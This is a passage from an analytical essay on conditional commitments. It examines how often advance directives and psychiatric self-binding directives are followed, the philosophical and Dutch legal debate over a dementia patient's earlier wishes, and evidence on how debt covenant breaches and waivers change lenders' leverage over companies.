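Even when a doctor has found the directive and can understand it, somebody has to decide that the patient is in the condition it describes. Living wills typically take effect when a patient is terminally ill, and doctors and families are slow to conclude that anyone is. Fagerlin and Schneider draw on a study by Joan Teno's team, which found that the documents were vague, that relatives were absent or overwhelmed, and that nobody regarded the patients as "absolutely, hopelessly ill", so it never seemed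 to be time to invoke the directive. The team saw no evidence that any doctor had unilaterally decided to disregard one.

These doctors and families weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. Patients with heart failure often die suddenly from an unpredictable complication, and their median prognosis on the day before death is still a 50 per cent chance of living another six months. If a directive takes effect "when I am dying", the people at the bedside may not see that this point has come until the last day, when treatment looks pointless whatever the patient wrote. SUPPORT found little difference between patients with and without directives, perhaps because doctors tended to apply the directive at about the point where they would have stopped treatment anyway.

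*Comparison of the end-of-life decisions of patients with hospital-acquired pneumonia* gives the same reason for late decisions in Korea, where doctors and families usually wait until death is imminent because survival is hard to predict. According to *New VSED Advance Directive*, people with dementia can live for many years without reaching the point at which most directives would withhold life-sustaining treatment. A more specific trigger, such as no longer recognising one's children, would arrive sooner, but somebody would still have to judge when that had happened.

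*Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* describes aggressive treatment as the default in most intensive care units, often without later reassessment. While people are unsure whether a directive applies, treatment therefore continues, and the directive can go unfollowed without anyone deciding to break it. In the terms used for the five outcomes, the trigger goes unacknowledged.

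An advance directive's trigger is easier to recognise when it is a single event. *The Impact of Signing Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders* found that 82.6 per cent of terminally ill patients in intensive care had signed a do-not-resuscitate order before they died. The orders were likely to lead staff to withhold resuscitation, but did not lead them to withdraw other treatment. A stopped heart is hard to overlook and forces a decision within seconds, whereas no comparable event marks when a ventilator has been running for too long.

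Families and doctors can also have motives for treating a prognosis as uncertain. A daughter who can't bear to lose her mother has a reason to think the prognosis is still uncertain, and so does a doctor who fears a lawsuit from the family. Fagerlin and Schneider point out that relatives may follow their own treatment preferences, and that doctors may see the family as the only people likely to sue. Teno's team found no open defiance, but that can't rule out readers who were reluctant to see that the directive's condition had been met, because the chart entry would be the same whether their doubt was honest or convenient.

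### How often care matched the request

Researchers have also compared what patients asked for with the care they received. Besides Teno and colleagues' 22 cases, Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which a quarter of patients received care inconsistent with their living wills. Three other, more detailed studies differ widely in whom they counted and what they measured.

*Advance directives and end-of-life decision-making in the ICU* looked at 64 intensive care patients who had written directives, typically about two years earlier. The researchers judged 44 of the directives applicable, and 43 of those refused life-sustaining measures.

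Silveira and colleagues (2010), in *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death*, surveyed proxies for 3,746 Americans aged 60 or over who died between 2000 and 2006. Of these people, 42.5 per cent had needed a decision about treatment, and 70.3 per cent of those could no longer make it themselves. A directive could therefore matter in about three deaths out of ten, and 67.6 per cent of those patients had one.

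Lee, Brumback and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment with ICU Admission among Patients*, studied a form usually known as a POLST. It is a medical order, so hospital staff don't have to translate a general wish into clinical instructions. The study covered 1,818 chronically ill people who had a POLST, died between 2010 and 2017, and spent time in one of two hospitals during their last six months. The researchers checked whether staff had admitted these patients to intensive care during their last hospital stay.

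| Study | Request | Care received |
|---|---|---|
| Teno and colleagues | Forgo life-sustaining treatment in the current condition (22 patients) | 9 received consistent treatment |
| *Advance directives and end-of-life decision-making in the ICU* | No life-sustaining measures (43 patients) | 77 per cent were on a ventilator and blood-pressure drugs in their last 24 hours |
| Silveira and colleagues | Limited care | 83.2 per cent received it |
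| Silveira and colleagues | Comfort care | 97.1 per cent received it |
| Silveira and colleagues | All care possible (10 patients) | 5 received it |
| Lee and colleagues | POLST for comfort measures only (401 patients) | 69 per cent stayed out of intensive care |
| Lee and colleagues | POLST for limited interventions (761 patients) | 54 per cent stayed out of intensive care |

The highest figures come from Silveira and colleagues, and these need the most careful interpretation. Nearly everyone with a living will in that study wanted limited or comfort care, and only 1.9 per cent wanted everything possible. If doctors gave comfort care to 90 out of 100 dying patients regardless of their documents, directives requesting comfort care would show 90 per cent concordance even if nobody opened them. The same proxies described both the directive and the care, and a proxy who helped to make the decisions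 may remember them as closer to the patient's wishes than they were.

Comparing patients with and without living wills gives a better idea of whether the documents affect care. After adjusting for other differences, Silveira and colleagues found that the odds of receiving all possible care were about a third as high for people with living wills as for people without them. For people who asked for all possible care, the odds of receiving it were about 23 times as high as for people who didn't ask. Only ten people had asked, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 115. This is still some evidence that asking had an effect, even though half of those who asked didn't receive all possible care.

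Because people choose whether to write a living will, those who do may differ from those who don't. Their relatives may already know and share their views, and they may want less treatment. In a Portuguese sample of 60 patients and 60 caregivers, *Portuguese Advance Directives* found that between 23 and 40 per cent chose invasive treatments and artificial organ support for the end of life. If the directives in Silveira and colleagues' study had included that many requests for full treatment, overall concordance might well have been lower.

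In Lee and colleagues' study, 38 per cent of patients with either kind of treatment-limiting order received intensive care that potentially conflicted with the order, so the concordance rate was lower than the rates in Silveira and colleagues' survey. But patients with comfort-only orders went to intensive care half as often as patients whose orders called for full treatment, 31 per cent against 62 per cent. SUPPORT found that directives made no comparable difference. The two studies measured different outcomes in different patients, and people with comfort-only orders may have been closer to death. Even so, a POLST probably changes care more than a general living will does.

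Lee and colleagues' choice of patients also affects the rate. They included only people who entered hospital and later died, so the figures omit orders that succeeded in keeping patients at home. The figures also omit patients whom staff took to intensive care against their orders and who then lived for years. The rate also depends on the use of intensive care as the measure, since intensive care doesn't always involve life support. Only 14 per cent of patients with comfort-only orders and 20 per cent of those with limited-intervention orders received ventilation, blood-pressure drugs, dialysis or CPR.

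Some differences between patients suggest that recognising the trigger remained a problem even with a medical order. Among people with comfort-only orders, 23 per cent of those with cancer received conflicting intensive care, compared with 36 per cent of those without. For dementia the figures were 21 and 34 per cent. Patients admitted after an accident were more likely to receive conflicting care, at 45 per cent compared with 27 per cent of the rest. Advanced cancer tends to follow a course that doctors recognise, whereas a fall may have little to do with the illness that led to the order. In coverage of the study by the trade publication HealthLeaders, one speaker gave the example of a chronically ill patient with a ruptured spleen, who might be happy to be on a ventilator because he would recover. The age of the order doesn't seem to explain the conflicting care. Lee's earlier analysis,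 *POLST-Discordant Intensive Care Near the End of Life*, found that neither the timing of the order nor whether the patient or a surrogate had signed it was independently associated with such care.

The worst result in the table may partly reflect delay. In the study of intensive care patients with applicable directives, doctors decided to withdraw treatment from 43 per cent within the last 48 hours of life and to withhold it from another 18 per cent. Many patients who had refused life support therefore received it and had it limited only near the end. This is closer to following the directive late than never following it, though the difference might matter little to a patient who wanted to avoid the ventilator altogether.

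### Whether directives are worth promoting

Fagerlin and Schneider concluded that governments and hospitals should stop urging everyone to sign living wills, and that Congress should repeal the Patient Self-Determination Act. They cited an estimate that the law's start-up costs for hospitals were about $102 million. They preferred powers of attorney, which require fewer and simpler choices from patients and leave the decision to someone who knows the actual circumstances. They would still consider a living will for a patient whose medical situation was plain, whose crisis was imminent and whose wishes were strong and specific.

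Their strongest claim was that researchers couldn't show that directives affected care. Silveira and colleagues later reported results that weaken this claim, and concluded that their findings supported the continued use of directives. *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units* provides similar evidence. It found directives among 28.6 per cent of patients whose treatment doctors had limited, compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. But the patients whose treatment was limited were also older and more often able to decide for themselves, so the directives may not have led to the limits. All 17 studies in *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units* were observational, so the same doubt applies to most of the evidence from intensive care. Directives probably influence care for some patients, but much less reliably than the concordance rates in Silveira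 and colleagues' survey suggest.

Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning*, argued that planning should prepare patients and their surrogates to make the best possible decisions with doctors when the time comes, rather than fix treatment in advance. Patients then don't need to foresee their illness, but they lose much of what a conditional commitment offers. A patient who distrusts her relatives' judgement, or fears that they won't be able to let her die, may want an instruction that doesn't depend on them.

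*Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients* describes continuing debate over advance care planning for healthy adults, but more agreement that seriously ill patients facing important decisions should discuss the goals of their care. This is close to the exception Fagerlin and Schneider allowed. Such patients can talk about an illness they already have and treatments they may soon need, so their instructions are more likely to fit the circumstances.

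A time-limited trial keeps the conditional form of an advance directive but shortens the time between the agreement and the decision. Doctors and the patient or family agree to try a treatment for a defined period and then judge it by clinical signs they chose beforehand. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* sets out a plan to test this approach in several hospitals. It notes one hypothesis that SUPPORT failed because it didn't work on doctors' behaviour in enough ways at once. In a time-limited trial, doctors have to reassess the patient on a set date, so treatment is less likely to continue simply because nobody has raised the question.

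## Whether a directive still binds a patient who has changed

A doctor may accept that the condition in an advance directive has been met and still hesitate because the patient no longer seems to want what she asked for. A patient who can still decide for herself can tell the doctor or amend the directive. Once she has lost that ability, someone else has to choose between following the directive and following what she now seems to want.

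### How often people change their minds

Earlier reviews suggested that people's wishes about end-of-life care stay fairly stable, so a directive would usually still match them later. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) attributes that result to studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. It reviews 25 more recent studies, covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference.

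That probably overstates how often a directive would be out of date. Murali and colleagues counted any change during a study, so they would include a patient who switched from comfort care to full treatment and back, even though her original directive would match her final wishes. Where a study gave several estimates, they used the highest. Among the 15 studies of good quality, each additional assessment was also associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed. If one patient in ten gave a different answer at each new interview simply because the question is hard, 10 per cent would have changed after one repeat interview, and 47 per cent would have changed at least once after six.

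Some of the change wasn't random, however. Several studies linked it to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis, and none linked it to age or gender. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. They may have learned something about hospitals that they didn't know when they wrote their directives. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward aggressive treatment, and they might return to their earlier view if somebody explained their illness. The first kind of change is a better reason to doubt a directive than the second.

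Some wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them to rate the importance of six aims. 86 per cent of them gave a stable rating to being comfortable, and at least 80 per cent did so for four other aims, including independence and staying out of hospital. Only 61 per cent gave a stable rating to extending life. The group was small, but the result raises doubts about living wills, which mostly concern treatments that extend life.

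People seem to change their documents less often. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) reports that 700 of 5,646 older adults in an American survey, or 12 per cent, changed whether their living will limited treatment over eight years. These people were probably healthier than the patients in the other studies, so fewer may have changed their minds. But some may have changed their minds without updating their living wills.

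Patients can change by adapting to illness. A healthy woman imagining life on dialysis thinks mainly of what she would lose. Once she is on it, she may find new routines, give up some ambitions and discover that she can still enjoy much of what she enjoyed before. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review, fits this account. Most patients would accept treatments such as resuscitation or ventilation in their current health, but fewer would when they imagined being terminally ill or dependent. The imagined states were worse than the real ones, so adaptation may not be the whole explanation.

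Even clear evidence that a patient has adapted to her condition wouldn't show that her earlier judgement was mistaken. She may have foreseen that dementia would leave her content with a life she then considered degrading, and written the directive to avoid that.

### How strictly people want doctors to obey

Patients can say in advance how strictly they want their directives followed. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked dialysis patients how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override their directives if that would be better for the patient. Some wanted to allow none, some wanted complete leeway, and others fell in between.

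A patient who gives her doctor leeway to depart from her directive has in effect written an escape clause into it, so a doctor who uses that leeway as she intended is still following the directive. Studies of concordance would count that decision as a failure, so some of the departures they record may be what the patient wanted, though few records would show this.

A directive could include the exception "unless something else would be better for me", but this doesn't specify an event that an outsider could check, so whoever interprets the clause has nearly complete control. This may suit a patient who trusts her relatives' judgement, but not one who wrote the directive because she doesn't trust it.

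### Margo and the authority of the earlier self

Most directives don't say how much leeway to allow, and philosophers disagree about what to do when they don't. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, called Margo, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student who visited her reported that she read mystery novels without keeping her place, painted much the same picture every day, and was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

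Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences, such as Margo's pleasure in painting. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well as a whole, such as raising one's children well or keeping one's dignity. A competent adult has the right to shape her life by her own view of her critical interests, even if others think that view unwise. Margo can no longer form such a view, so Dworkin held that her earlier one still governs, and that treating her would violate her autonomy. He allowed that doctors might find it unforgivable to let such a happy woman die, and might have good reasons other than her autonomy to save her.

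Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should give priority to the patient as she is now. Margo enjoys her life and would lose it if they followed her directive. When she signed it, she may have known little about what dementia would be like for her, and she had no chance to reconsider after finding out. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. Some philosophers go further and ask whether a person who has lost nearly all her memories and aims is still the person who signed.

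Dresser's position avoids letting a happy woman die because of a plan she has forgotten. But it also takes away most of the directive's force, because a document that doctors follow only when it agrees with the patient's present welfare is only evidence of that welfare. Dworkin's position is uncomfortable in the opposite case. If Margo had demanded every possible treatment, and treatment now caused her pain and terror that she couldn't understand, her earlier convictions would seem to count in favour of continuing it.

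In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's assumption that someone who can't survey her whole life can no longer have critical interests. Jaworska thought that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. A person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or bases her self-worth on it. She doesn't need to remember her life story to do this, though she may need other people's help to work out how to act on her values.

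On this account, the answer depends on what painting means to Margo. If she takes pride in it and would feel ashamed to do it badly, she still has a view about what matters, and doctors should be guided by that view. If she only likes the colours, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to set the directive aside. I find this the most convincing of the three because it explains why a patient's present attitudes can have authority as well as arouse sympathy. But the doctor then has another difficult condition to judge, which may hold one day and not a few days later.

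### The Dutch Supreme Court's ruling

In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court decided a real case of this kind. A woman with Alzheimer's disease had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia, but also that she would decide when the time was right. By the time she entered a nursing home, she could no longer make that decision. She often said she wanted to die, but at other times said it wasn't yet time. Her doctor concluded that she was suffering unbearably, put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and ended her life. Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague cleared her.

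The Supreme Court upheld that outcome, holding that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will. The request must cover that situation, and the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may consider what the patient meant as well as her literal words. They must also watch for behaviour or remarks suggesting that her condition isn't the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

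The court's approach combines parts of the philosophical positions. As Dworkin would want, the earlier request supplies the consent the patient can no longer give. The requirement of present suffering addresses Dresser's concern and would rule out euthanasia for a contented Margo, whatever she had written. On Jaworska's account, the woman's "not yet" would be the crucial evidence. If it expressed something she still valued about being alive, it should have counted against the request, but if she no longer understood the question, it was much weaker evidence.

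Margo's refusal of antibiotics would fall under different rules. Dutch law has made advance refusals of treatment binding since 1995, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. A directive can therefore require a Dutch doctor to let a contented patient die of an infection, but it can't authorise the doctor to end her life.

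The ruling gave doctors legal room to act, but Coers (2024) reports that they still find it hard to judge whether such cases meet the law's requirements. In focus groups, legal experts stressed that it is important to consider the patient's current wishes. The written request, however, matters most when those wishes are hardest to interpret.

### Asking to be overruled

During a manic episode, a person with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment that she would want when well, so she may instruct doctors in advance to treat her anyway. Such documents are called self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. She expects to abandon her plan, so she asks other people to carry it out instead of relying on resolute choice, the ability to follow a plan because one adopted it.

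*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, distinguishes these documents from two related ones. A patient can write and sign an ordinary psychiatric advance directive alone. A joint crisis plan needs the agreement of someone from the treatment team. A self-binding directive needs that agreement too, but the patient also uses it to consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment, and can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers.

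These cases differ from Margo's because the patient usually recovers. Afterwards she can say whether the doctors were right to overrule her, and she can amend the directive before the next episode. She may also have had several episodes already, and so know more about the state she is planning for than a healthy person can know about dementia.

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with legislation specific to self-binding directives. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares three European countries, anyone there aged 16 or over who has mental capacity can write a directive with the professional treating them, and an independent physician must confirm that capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment and the treatment to give, set a maximum duration, and state when treatment must stop.

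When those circumstances arrive, the treatment team needs legal authorisation before it can begin compulsory care. Getting it can take more than four weeks, and by then a manic episode may already have done much of its damage. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* describes the tests a judge applies to compulsory care in general. The patient must have a mental disorder that creates a risk of harm, and the care must be proportionate and a last resort. If a judge applied those tests just as strictly to a self-binding directive, the directive would add little for a patient who wanted help before she became dangerous. The explanatory notes to a draft Dutch bill on internetconsultatie.nl describe a shorter procedure for requests based on a directive.

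An interview study of Dutch patients and professionals, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that completion rates for directives have stayed very low since the first Dutch rules took effect in 2008, and that professionals rarely base compulsory care on a directive. The safeguards protect patients from compulsion they didn't really choose, but the delay defeats the directive's main purpose.

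Dutch law also gives psychiatric patients' advance requests for treatment more weight than their advance refusals. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that a person with a mental health condition can refuse treatment in advance, but doctors may override that refusal if the person poses a risk of serious harm and meets the legal criteria for involuntary treatment.

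Self-binding has considerable support among people who might use it. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it.

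Among the 463 supporters who gave usable reasons, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. One already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40 per cent argued that their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One enjoyed being manic and found it productive, but expected a psychiatrist to press for a plan to treat it. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Half of the opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date before anyone revised it.

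The survey probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder generally. Only about 5.6 per cent of those on the mailing list completed it, counting carers as well as patients. The question began by telling respondents that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. It then asked whether a care plan should stand even if its writer disagreed with it during an episode. It didn't mention detention or forced medication, which might have changed some supporters' answers. However, some supporters knew compulsion first-hand. Among respondents who gave reasons, 36 per cent of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25 per cent of opponents.

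Gergel and colleagues used these results to challenge the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which wants to abolish involuntary treatment but also supports a right to plan ahead. Those aims conflict when a patient writes a self-binding directive. The survey shows that many patients would choose to be overruled, which is a good reason to let them write such directives. But the survey doesn't settle whether their earlier choice should prevail over a later refusal, because the minority who defend their thinking when unwell dispute that it should.

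### Two trials of planning ahead

Randomised trials have tested milder forms of psychiatric planning, in which patients record their preferences without binding themselves to accept compulsory treatment. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013) reports an English trial, CRIMSON. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial in which trained people with their own experience of mental illness helped patients write directives.

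| | Thornicroft and colleagues | Tinland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 569 | 394 |
| Required history | A psychiatric admission in the past two years | A compulsory admission in the past year |
| Follow-up | 18 months | 12 months |
| Compulsory admission, planning group | 18% | 27.0% |
| Compulsory admission, usual care | 20% | 39.9% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.90 (0.58 to 1.39) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.92) |

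An odds ratio below 1 favours planning. The French trial found a clear benefit and CRIMSON didn't, but their intervals overlap a good deal. CRIMSON's interval includes a substantial benefit, partly because compulsory admission was less common than expected. Barrett, Waheed and colleagues (2013) report in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment* that they had planned for a rate of 30 per cent under usual care. Usual care in England was also supposed to include a written crisis plan, so the two groups' care may not have differed much.

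Low completion doesn't explain the weaker English result. *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* reports that 221 of the 285 people assigned to CRIMSON's planning group (78 per cent) completed the process. In France, only 107 of 196 people (55 per cent) completed a directive.

The clinicians' part probably mattered more. Henderson, Farrelly and colleagues (2015), in *Joint crisis planning in mental health care*, explain that a joint crisis plan depends on discussion between the patient and the treatment team, led by a professional from outside the team. Thornicroft and colleagues found evidence that some sites hadn't fully implemented the plans, and that teams had made the discussion part of routine review meetings that didn't actively include patients' preferences. *Barriers to shared decision making in mental health care* drew on interviews and focus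 groups with 45 clinicians and 50 patients from the trial. The clinicians were ambivalent about care planning, thought they were already sharing decisions, doubted whether some of the patients' choices were clinically appropriate, and thought there were few choices to offer.

In an earlier, smaller English trial, 13 per cent of patients with joint crisis plans received compulsory treatment, compared with 27 per cent of those without. *Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference between the two English trials to the clinicians' commitment. Most teams in the smaller trial knew the nurse who led the discussions, whereas CRIMSON's facilitators were strangers to the teams and, by this account, less senior. Barrett and colleagues, however, describe them as senior mental health nurses, so familiarity may have mattered more than rank. The explanation is plausible, but researchers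 proposed it after seeing the results. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, recommended that any new trial assess staff attitudes and readiness beforehand and monitor them throughout.

In the French trial, 107 people in the planning group completed a directive. Twenty-nine of them used it in a crisis during the year, and staff complied in 22 of those cases (76 per cent). That rate is fairly good, but it excludes crises in which nobody produced a directive. Seventy people in the group entered a psychiatric hospital at least once, so at least 41 of them did so without using one. Many of these had probably never written a directive. Others may have had one that the hospital didn't know about, because staff depended on the patient, a companion or an informed carer to mention it.

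At the usual-care rate, about 78 people in the planning group would have had a compulsory admission, compared with the 53 who did. Even if every directive that staff followed had prevented a compulsory admission, that would account for only 22 of the 25 fewer cases. Chance could explain the gap, since the estimate is imprecise. Psychiatrists also knew which patients were in the planning group, which may have affected their decisions to use compulsion. But writing the directive may have helped patients even when nobody consulted it. They reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of control over their lives.

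Tinland and colleagues found no significant difference in the total number of people admitted. They suggest that planning made patients more willing to enter hospital voluntarily when a crisis came. If so, planning worked partly by preventing the refusal that a self-binding directive is meant to override.

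## How contracts fare when circumstances change

Patients can rarely penalize anyone for ignoring an advance directive, but a bank that lends under a covenant can demand repayment when the borrower breaches it, or charge the borrower for not doing so. Covenants also provide unusually good evidence about conditional commitments. Their triggers are numerical, and American public companies must disclose breaches in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so researchers can count how often the condition arrived.

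### One covenant in numbers

Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, list the financial covenants in American corporate loans made between 1994 and 2005. The most common one limits a company's debt to some multiple of its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). Suppose a company with $350 million of debt and yearly EBITDA of $100 million promises to keep its debt at no more than four times EBITDA. Its ratio is 3.5 when it signs. Two years later, its EBITDA has fallen to $80 million and the ratio has risen to about 4.4, so the company is in breach even though it has borrowed nothing more and missed no payment. To comply again, it would have to repay $30 million or earn another $7.5 million a year.

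The breach counts as a default. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023) explains that the lender may then cancel any credit it has promised but not yet paid out, recall the loan and seize collateral. The contract allows these steps but doesn't require them, so a lender that waives the breach isn't breaking a promise of its own.

Recalling the loan is usually a poor choice for the lender. Suppose a hurried sale of the company's assets would bring the lender $250 million. If the lender waits, it has a 90% chance of getting back the full $350 million and a 10% chance of getting only $200 million. Waiting is worth $335 million on average, so the lender would rather waive the breach. By Schelling's test, a threat to recall the loan isn't very believable.

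But the lender can also threaten a smaller step, such as cancelling an unused credit line. Losing the line might cost the company $10 million in abandoned plans. Cancelling it costs the lender little, so the company has reason to believe the threat and would pay up to $10 million for a waiver that keeps the line open.

Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) describe such a bargain in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*. In 2005 Digital Generation Systems broke a debt covenant. Its lenders waived the breach, but in return they cut its credit line from $15.0 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point, halved its allowance for capital spending and tightened the limits on its dividends. The company mentioned no danger of a missed payment in its filing, and its cash flow was very strong the following year.

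### How often borrowers breach and lenders waive

Dichev and Skinner (2002) report in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as trip wires. They found that breaches were fairly common and didn't necessarily mean the borrower was in financial distress. Chava and Roberts built their data in a similar way and found that borrowers breached 32 per cent of the deals that set a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts, and 25 per cent of those that set a minimum net worth.

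Other researchers counted companies instead of deals. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), by Nini, Smith and Sufi, reports that 10 to 20 per cent of American non-financial public companies were in breach in any given year from 1996 to 2008. The earlier working paper reports that nearly 40 per cent were in breach at some point in that period, and that lenders almost always waived the breach.

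Many of these waivers have little consequence for the borrower. For each new breach in their sample, Griffin and colleagues checked whether the lender raised the interest rate, cut the credit available, required early repayment, or forced the company to sell assets or raise capital. In more than half of the cases, the lender did none of these. The researchers also cite an earlier count of 128 breaches from the 1980s, in which lenders waived 45 per cent without changing the terms.

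Griffin and colleagues treat a waiver without consequences as a sign that the covenant gave a false alarm. Companies that received such waivers had less debt and more cash than the others, which supports that reading. But the classification depends on the lender's decision, so a lender that was lenient with a valued customer would look the same as one that investigated and found nothing wrong.

Lenders and borrowers also rewrite loans for reasons unconnected with a breach. In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 American loan agreements made between 1996 and 2005. Of the loans that had terms longer than a year and outcomes they could observe, over 90 per cent had their interest rate, amount or repayment date renegotiated before they fell due, on average before half the term had passed. Fewer than 18 per cent of these renegotiations were connected,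 even indirectly, with a covenant breach or a missed payment. Many followed good news, such as growth in the borrower's assets, which made it easier for the borrower to threaten to borrow elsewhere. Roberts, who also counted later changes to each loan, found in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it five times, or about every nine months.

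A borrower can't rewrite a loan contract alone, so frequent amendment doesn't show that these contracts are failing. If several banks have lent together, a simple majority can usually approve a waiver or a minor change, but changes to the interest rate, the repayment date or the collateral often require every bank's consent. The borrower nearly always pays a fee for the amendment.

Companies sometimes agree an amendment just before they would have breached a contract, so a count of breaches alone would miss them. In *CovenantAI*, Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff (2025) trained a language model to find breaches, waivers and amendments in the filings of 11,851 companies from 1996 to 2022. In a typical year, about 6 per cent of companies with strong credit ratings agreed an amendment without having breached anything. In 2020, when the pandemic cut earnings, about 20 per cent did.

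The timing of an amendment seems to matter to investors. In early results, Saunders and colleagues found that a loan's market price stayed fairly steady when the parties amended it before a breach, but fell sharply when they did so only afterwards. Early amendments may reassure investors, but the companies that can get them may also be healthier to begin with.

### What a breach changes

It is hard to tell how a breach affects a company, because companies in breach are usually doing badly already and might have cut their spending anyway. Chava and Roberts dealt with this by comparing companies just above and just below the threshold for a breach. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company worth $0.95 billion should be much like one worth $1.05 billion, except that its lender can recall the loan. A sudden difference in behaviour at the threshold is therefore likely to come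 from the breach.

In Chava and Roberts's group with short-term asset covenants, average investment fell from 8.6 per cent of the company's capital per quarter before a breach to 5.1 per cent after it. After they adjusted for the company's performance and its distance from the threshold, the drop across both groups was about one percentage point per quarter, or 13 per cent of earlier investment. Declining business probably explains most of the raw fall, but the breach itself seems to have reduced investment too.

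That effect was uneven. Investment fell by 2.3 per cent of capital at companies that had borrowed from a single lender, compared with 0.3 per cent at those borrowing from a large group of lenders. It fell by 1.7 per cent where borrower and lender had no previous dealings, and by 0.2 per cent where they had a long relationship. A breach may have been little more than a formality for a borrower whose bank knew it well.

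These figures are somewhat uncertain because Chava and Roberts identified breaches by comparing company accounts with recorded thresholds, which the parties may have changed since. Saunders and colleagues found that yearly breach rates calculated this way correlated at only 0.26 with their own rates.

Nini and colleagues, using breaches that companies had reported themselves, also found large changes. The typical company's assets grew by 10 per cent in the year before a breach and shrank by 6 per cent in the year after it. Companies also cut back on acquisitions and on payments to shareholders. The share of companies forcing out their chief executive was steady at about 1.5 per cent per quarter before the breach, rose above 3 per cent in the quarter of the breach, and reached nearly 4 per cent in the next. Another study, *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence* (2018), found that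 the number of independent directors on a company's board rose by about 24 per cent after a breach, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors.

Dismissals of chief executives increased when the lenders gained their new rights. The rate had stayed flat for at least a year while results got worse, which suggests that the increase wasn't only due to shareholders reacting to poor results. A covenant about debt and earnings has no terms about directors or chief executives, so these changes are good evidence that a breach gives lenders general influence over the company as well as the remedies in the contract.

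Whether lenders use that influence well is less certain. Nini and colleagues found that after a breach, cash flow recovered and shareholders earned about 5 per cent a year more than they would have on comparable investments. Chava and Roberts warn that a lender may block good projects along with bad ones. Griffin and colleagues cite evidence from the 2008 financial crisis that banks in poor health were more likely to cut credit after a breach, even when the borrower was sound. If another party has power over the response, the response will partly reflect that party's own needs.

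Covenants can also change the behaviour of borrowers that never breach them. Economists test for this by checking whether unusually many companies report figures just on the safe side of a threshold. Dichev and Skinner found clear evidence that borrowers try to stay on the safe side. In *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the work and got generally similar results for the same years, though these depended somewhat on how finely they grouped the figures. Some of these companies may have become more cautious, while others may have chosen accounting methods that made their figures look better.

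The evidence suggests that a covenant can change conduct even though lenders rarely apply the full written penalty. It works mainly by giving the lender more bargaining power after a breach. But individual cases vary widely around the average, and more than half of breaches ended without any serious change to the loan.

### Why covenants became looser

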